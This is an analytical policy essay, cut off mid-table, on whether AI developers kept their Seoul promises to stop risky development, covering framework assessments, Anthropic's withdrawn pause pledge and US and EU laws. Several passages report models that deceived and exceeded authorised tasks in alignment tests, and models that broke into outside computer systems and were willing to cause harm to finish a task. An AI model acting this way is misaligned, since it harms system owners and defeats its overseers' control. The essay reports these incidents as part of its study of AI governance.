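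The British hosts did not really answer the criticism that the promise was voluntary. Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and stressed that companies from several continents had signed.

Bryant put the same point to Bhatti in the Commons, asking whether companies were "still marking their own homework" and whether the Bletchley promises had been "just empty words". He said a Labour government would require the most powerful developers to report before training models above a capability threshold, test them for safety and protect them from theft. Bhatti conceded that the agreements were voluntary. He said the government would legislate "when the time is right", but did not say how it would decide when that was. Labour won the general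 election that July, and in January 2025 the new government said it intended to introduce binding requirements that would "build on the voluntary commitments" from Seoul and Bletchley (UK Parliament, 2025).

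## What the Seoul signatories did afterwards

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. When a model came close to a published threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards and released it. Each company also held back a model in 2026, but for other reasons. Anthropic, the first developer to promise a pause, withdrew that promise in February 2026.

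### Who published a framework

Several companies published their frameworks only days before the February 2025 deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI issued a draft. METR counted twelve published policies soon afterwards. The number had not changed when SaferAI, Siméon Campos's non-profit, assessed the frameworks late that year, and METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still has the same twelve.

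Ten of the twelve come from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. IBM has summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. METR found nothing from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

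Some of these companies may believe that their models are too weak to need thresholds. That would justify a short framework but not the lack of one, since they had promised to publish one whatever their models could do. Cohere and Naver, which were not among the leading developers either, each produced one. The eight companies faced no penalty.

All three Chinese signatories are among the eight. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers continued to work on their domestic promises instead. In July 2025 they updated their December 2024 commitments, adding a pledge to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

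The same month, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protections, and "red lines", which can trigger limits on further development or release. This is much closer to a stop condition than anything in the industry's own commitments, but neither organisation had signed at Seoul.

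### SaferAI's assessment

SaferAI's researchers gave the twelve frameworks low marks. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they took practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 65 weighted criteria. They grouped these into four dimensions that count equally:

- risk identification: which dangers the company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm
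- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and what evidence would show that a model exceeds it
- risk treatment: which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and what outsiders learn

A company scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 percent if it addressed the criterion moderately well, and 100 percent if nobody could reasonably ask for more. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

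Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The table's last column gives the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best available answer to each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
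| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The researchers chose a demanding standard, and an industry that began writing such policies in 2023 was bound to compare poorly with one that had decades of accidents to learn from. The gap between 18 and 54 percent is more informative, because it means the typical company could have tripled its score by borrowing from its competitors' policies.

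The ranking itself deserves less weight. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third, and it scored what companies wrote, not what they did or whether their thresholds were sensible. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

SaferAI's most important complaint was that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Most thresholds still relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much help that meant. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against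 misuse, such as attackers getting past them less than 1 percent of the time. Many also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause, and did not specify who had the final say.

One criterion covered the central Seoul promise, to halt if safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got the highest score, 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. So most of the companies that published a framework as promised did not include a clear promise to stop.

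### When five leading developers would stop

The table gives Anthropic's stop condition as of July 2026 and the other four as they stood in 2025, when SaferAI assessed them.

| Developer | When it would stop | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would delay a model able to automate AI research until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained | It promises this only if it has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
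| OpenAI | It would halt development at its "Critical" level of capability | It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It makes no clear, binding promise to halt | It describes safeguards that it "may" use |
| Meta | It would stop developing a "critical" model if mitigations failed | The model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
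| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | The risks must be "material and unjustifiable" |

SaferAI was generous to give xAI's stop condition the same 50 percent score as OpenAI's. xAI says only that it "may" act if it finds a risk unjustifiable, so it would keep its promise even if it did nothing.

Google DeepMind explained its thresholds better than it explained what it would do if a model reached them. It matched each threshold to a security level defined by the research organisation RAND and gave reasons for the match, which few competitors did, but it only "recommended" those levels. It called its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) exploratory, and declined to say what risk it would accept from misalignment.

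Read literally, Meta's word "uniquely" could mean that the second company to reach a dangerous capability would never have to stop. For example, if two companies had models that could break into well-defended corporate networks without human help, neither model would uniquely enable the attack.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It said such a release would increase the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. To relax them, OpenAI would have to confirm that the release had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

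For example, suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 90 and still block far more than the rival. It could argue that the overall danger had hardly changed, since anyone it turned away would use the other model.

SaferAI's researchers objected that clauses of this kind tie a company's standards to what its competitors do rather than to the danger. They warned that standards could fall across the industry as a result. OpenAI's conditions should slow this decline but might not prevent it. Once OpenAI moved to 90, a third company with a similar clause could cite both competitors and settle on 85.

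Anthropic had seen this problem in 2023, when it excluded other companies' models from the baseline it used to measure danger. But by May 2025 it had added a clause like OpenAI's. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would be adding little to the risk.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

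Anthropic loosened its 2023 policy in stages. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main steps:

- October 2024: Anthropic tested models for improvements made after training every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It dropped the rule that an alarm should sound at about a sixth of the dangerous level, saying that nobody could yet calculate the right margin. Signs that a model could survive and copy itself no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically.
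- March 2025: Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.
- April 2026: Anthropic added that it might consider pausing even when the new policy did not require it.

Until the rewrite, Anthropic had kept the core of the original promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now in the second category, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

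Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay, which covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computation and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the speed, two years' progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not qualify just because progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. If other obstacles slowed research by as much as the tools sped it up, the threshold would not be met.

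Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, adopts this policy and builds such a model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can already make that case, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But Alder has promised no delay if one close competitor is careless, or if it cannot find out what its competitors are doing. The latter is the most likely situation in a secretive industry.

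The promise therefore does not apply when a developer is under the most pressure to continue. It also does not cover a model that could help terrorists design new biological weapons but could not automate AI research, even if Anthropic were far ahead. For such models, the company plans safeguards at least as strong as those it adopted in 2025, but it does not promise to wait for the stricter ones it recommends to the industry.

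Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so it could not use them to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, for which it cited RAND's finding that security able to stop attacks by the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

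Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

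Sundar Pichai had made much the same argument against the pause letter in 2023, while Anthropic was preparing a policy that assumed one company could reasonably stop on its own. The argument is serious, but Anthropic withdrew the promise before competition had tested it, and acknowledged that no developer had yet had to choose between pausing and letting careless rivals take the lead.

The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason. It explains why Anthropic had trouble convincing others, but a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be able to stop.

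Critics focused on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode later listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. Dario Amodei replied that the policy needed flexibility. He listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests aggressively, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz accepted that these steps were costly but thought that circumstances had forced Anthropic to take several of them.

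The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives a more favourable account in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It agreed that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause but stressed that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also took on new duties, and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not firm commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards against biological misuse, almost three months early.

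It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. Signatories may change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. But the Seoul text makes no exception for competition, and Anthropic's new promise depends on what its rivals do.

In November 2026 Amodei offered a looser assurance. He argued that pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Like Sam Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate, this gives outsiders no way to tell when the condition has been met.

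### What happened near the thresholds

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its models had become good enough to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of their helping someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon was low. But it had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give such help, and passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and developers had stronger models by the time such trials ended.

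Anthropic therefore acted as though the model might have reached the threshold. It added classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights. It did not announce a halt to training, and it later said that the safeguards had placed a reasonable burden on its operations.

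Just over a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal it. That is plausible for biological weapons, but the timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could achieve by the launch.

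OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer to complete tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the rating as a precaution. It added safeguards and released the model the same day, and it too announced no halt to training.

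In both cases, a published threshold led a company to take a burdensome step without waiting for proof, as Holden Karnofsky had hoped. But the safeguards were ready in time, so neither case tested whether the company would have stopped without them.

xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability, according to SaferAI's researchers. The following month xAI published its final framework without them. It had also promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

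By 2026, developers were more willing to delay releases. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

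OpenAI gave up a planned product by holding the model back. But Jain cited the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework measure dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The company did not announce a halt to training, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

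OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to stopping training after a series of incidents that summer in which their models broke into outside computer systems. Both reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic's incidents occurred during tests of hacking ability for which it had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

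On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer if Anthropic was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company held back only the general release. Amodei presented the company's recent steps as voluntary, and its policy did not require it to delay a model for this reason.

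*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. Investors evidently did not expect it to harm the company much. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a serious loss, though six weeks without a new flagship model can still reduce sales.

| Case | Training | Release | Safeguards | What prompted the decision |
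|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No halt announced | Went ahead | Added | Anthropic could not rule out a published threshold |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No halt announced | Went ahead | Added | OpenAI could not rule out a published threshold |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2026 | Slowed in part | Not the main issue | Anthropic improved its security | Models broke into outside systems |
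| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No halt announced | Shelved | Successor released in November | The model failed alignment tests |
| Anthropic, next model, November 2026 | No halt announced | Delayed by at least six weeks | In development | Amodei wanted stronger protections first |

The published thresholds led companies to add safeguards, while the delays resulted from incidents, alignment tests and executives' judgement. A company can hardly write a threshold for every way a model might misbehave, so it needs some freedom to act on other evidence. But outsiders cannot hold it to a standard it has not published. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, perhaps nobody outside the company would have known that the model had failed.

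### How far outsiders can check

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing developers. An auditor needs a clear claim to test, and Cotra points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could prove or disprove. There is also no accepted way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well in an alignment test may simply have learned in training how to pass it.

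Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more to examine, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

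Access has improved since then. In a trial that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data for a review of part of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But it thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then, and it could not settle the question even with this much information.

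METR had much less information in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this claim by arguing that the company's models probably could not do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the damage if any existed. The report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and includes Claude's review of the argument.

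Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic's strongest argument, that its models have limited capabilities, will weaken as the models improve.

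The three reviewers described their own work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But readers had to trust that Anthropic would have done the same if the review had been harsher. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had promised not to interfere with what outside testers found.

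Anthropic's current policy gives more independence to the outside reviewers the company must appoint in certain circumstances. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators embedded in the company.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

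## Whether lawmakers made the promise to stop binding

Legislators in California and New York voted to ban the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the states' governors kept both bans from taking effect. Three American states have since passed laws that make large developers publish safety frameworks and follow them, but each company decides whether its framework includes a promise to stop. The European Union has come closest to making the Seoul promise binding, with a voluntary code that helps companies comply with its AI Act.

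### The thresholds that governments had planned

Ministers at Seoul had planned to bring proposals for shared risk thresholds to the Paris summit of February 2025. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advised governments and companies to settle for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to leave a margin of safety for errors in estimating risk. It also reported that the Future Society, a non-profit, and its partners had called in January for the summit to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary promises.

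The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. In it they "note" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits, using the same noncommittal verb as the leaders at Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign, though Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

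At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than eighty countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration. It was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and again set no thresholds. Leading developers made new voluntary commitments there, but these concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

Even willing governments would have struggled to agree. Raman and colleagues warned that estimates of rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Their November 2024 draft covered dangerous capabilities that people could misuse, but three months later they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. Governments would also have had to decide which risks to include before they could agree on any numbers.

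The lack of shared thresholds also weakened the companies' promise. The Seoul signatories had agreed to keep their own thresholds consistent with international agreements that their home governments joined, but governments never agreed on any shared thresholds.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, three months after Seoul, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a cost of over $100 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

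It banned developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Engineers at Alder, the hypothetical developer, could not have used such a model to write software, even if Alder kept it from customers. The Seoul commitments had left open whether a developer could do this.

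Legislators were less strict about training. The bill's ban did not prohibit developers from finishing a dangerous model, though the bill also referred to a duty to take reasonable care "to avoid producing" one.

Before training began, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", meaning that it could stop the training and switch off every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write down when it would do so, but the bill let it choose the conditions.

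Operators of large computing clusters would have had similar duties. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. These provisions would have given California some of the tools needed for a moratorium, though they would not have imposed one.

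Companies would also have had to get a yearly independent audit from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30 percent. Most violations would have carried these fines only if they caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

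OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed the Seoul commitments, opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic at first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose xAI had also signed at Seoul, supported the bill.

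Brookings found it misleading to complain, as opponents often did, that no developer could prove a model safe. When researchers at the California Institute of Technology called it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model would cause catastrophe, the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from certainty. Legislators then replaced even that standard with "reasonable care", a familiar test in negligence law.

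Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

Newsom's point about size was reasonable, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. He was not necessarily inconsistent, because a crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law than in a ban. But his signing SB 53 does suggest that he objected more to what the earlier bill required of large developers than to how it identified them. As for evidence, a later California State Assembly analysis pointed out that waiting for stronger signs of danger could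 make mitigation impossible if AI capabilities improved suddenly.

Companies' opposition to SB 1047 does not prove that they signed the Seoul promise insincerely. The bill went well beyond that promise by adding audits, fines and rules for computing clusters, and a company can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws. But the bill's ban on risky releases was close to what these companies had promised in May, and Congress has not passed a national version for them to support.

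### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose models, but it states this duty in general terms. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission therefore spent nine months leading work on a more detailed code, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks.

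Under its Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, a signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risks again from the beginning before going ahead.

This rule is a firmer version of the Seoul stop condition because it applies whenever a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, not only in extreme cases. It also explicitly covers use, so a company cannot avoid it by limiting a model to its own staff. The rule makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, although a company might try to write one into its own criteria.

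The company still chooses those criteria. For each risk, it must normally define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, Alder might place a model that can explain a published laboratory method in one tier and a model that can coach a novice through building a weapon in the next. It would have to estimate when it would build a model in the higher tier and describe the safeguards it would need by then. A company must also add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.

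According to Pistillo, an earlier draft of the Code asked signatories to define their tiers, where possible, on a scale comparable across companies. The final rule on tiers contains no such request, and the drafters, like the governments at Paris, ended up without a shared threshold.

Outsiders can see more than they could under the Seoul commitments. A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of its framework. Before putting a model on the market, it must also send the office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. This resembles the pause letter's burden of proof, except that the company makes its case before selling the model rather than before training it, and doesn't have to wait for approval.

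The Code is voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties, which have applied since August 2025, but must find another way to show that it meets them. The European Commission (2025) says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

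Under the Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026, but only over models on the European market.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, but the Code requires it to give one to the AI Office for any model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rule on stopping.

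Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was objecting to the whole Code, which also covers copyright and transparency. His criticism has some merit for the stop rule, since the Act does not expressly require companies to stop developing a model whose risks are unacceptable. But Meta's own framework already contained a similar promise.

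Anthropic's signature is awkward for a different reason. Under the Code, the company agreed to proceed only if it judged the risks acceptable, whatever its competitors did. But seven months after the Commission published the Code, Anthropic withdrew its own unconditional promise to pause.

Enforcement will depend on the AI Office's staff. The experts who led work on the chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that its employees were already busy with urgent deadlines. They wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but feared that the Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations would soon cover hundreds of models.

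### What California kept in SB 53

After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, based on their report. A California State Assembly analysis described it as taking "a very light-touch approach". Legislators dropped an earlier version's requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, supporting it more clearly than it had supported SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

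SB 53 does not ban the release of any model. It requires a large developer to write, implement, publish and "comply with" a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The developer must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not retaliate against employees who disclose a catastrophic danger.

The words "comply with" matter most for the promise to stop. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can face a fine for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If Alder's framework says it will not release a model above a certain threshold, and Alder then releases one, the attorney general can sue.

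Three features of the law limit how much this matters. First, the fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation. If each of Alder's 60,000 chips costs $2 an hour, its three-month training run costs about $260 million, and the fine would be less than 0.5% of that. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost Alder $26 million.

Alder can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law requires Alder to describe how it sets thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews them when deciding whether to release a model, but Alder does not have to promise that any result will make it stop.

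The law may even discourage clear promises, because the attorney general can enforce "we will halt training" but not "we may consider halting." Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders cannot assume that every promise in the policy is enforceable under the law.

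### How New York's RAISE Act lost its ban

New York's legislature passed a stronger law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as RAISE, in June 2025. Under the act, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting without meaningful human control.

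"Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing. The ban was therefore nearly the same as the one in SB 1047 and, like that bill, it did not forbid training. A developer also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deployment. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek an injunction.

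Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December on the condition that legislators would amend it. DLA Piper (2025) reported that she and the legislators had apparently agreed to remove the ban, but that it was unclear whether the duty to implement safeguards would survive. The amendments removed that duty. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and most of the changes brought it into line with California's law.

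The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeals and replaces the original text. "Deploy" now means making a model available to others, so it no longer covers internal use. The maximum fines have fallen to $1 million and $3 million, and the section on violations no longer mentions injunctions. Cooley also lists an annual audit among the provisions removed, but the bill legislators passed in June 2025 did not contain one.

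One argument for the amendments was consistency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes concern that companies operating across the country would face different rules in different states. That is a good reason to use the same definitions and forms in both states, but a weaker reason to drop the ban, since a company could have obeyed both New York's ban and California's disclosure rules.

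New York added some duties that California lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a fee. This is a legal condition on development itself, which even SB 1047's release ban was not, but it works like a business registration because it doesn't restrict what a company can train once it has filed and paid.

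### Audits in Illinois

Illinois addressed another weakness of the Seoul promise, which did not require anyone to check whether companies kept it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that the law requires annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York does.

An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how these audits would work. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

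If Alder's framework includes a stop condition and Alder ignores it, an auditor should notice. But the audit is annual, so the public might not learn of the breach until long after the release. The auditor's job is also limited to checking whether Alder followed its rules, not whether those rules were strict enough.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The local broadcaster Rewind 93.5 reported that legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others about auditors' qualifications and protecting confidential information. The broadcaster also reported a maximum fine of $3 million per violation. Illinois did not revive the ban on risky releases that its two predecessors had considered.

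### Which parts became law

The table separates the duty to stop from the duties to publish, report and undergo an audit. RAISE appears twice because its two texts differ on the duty to stop.

| Measure | Publish a framework | Report serious incidents | Independent audit | Stop if the risk is too high | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
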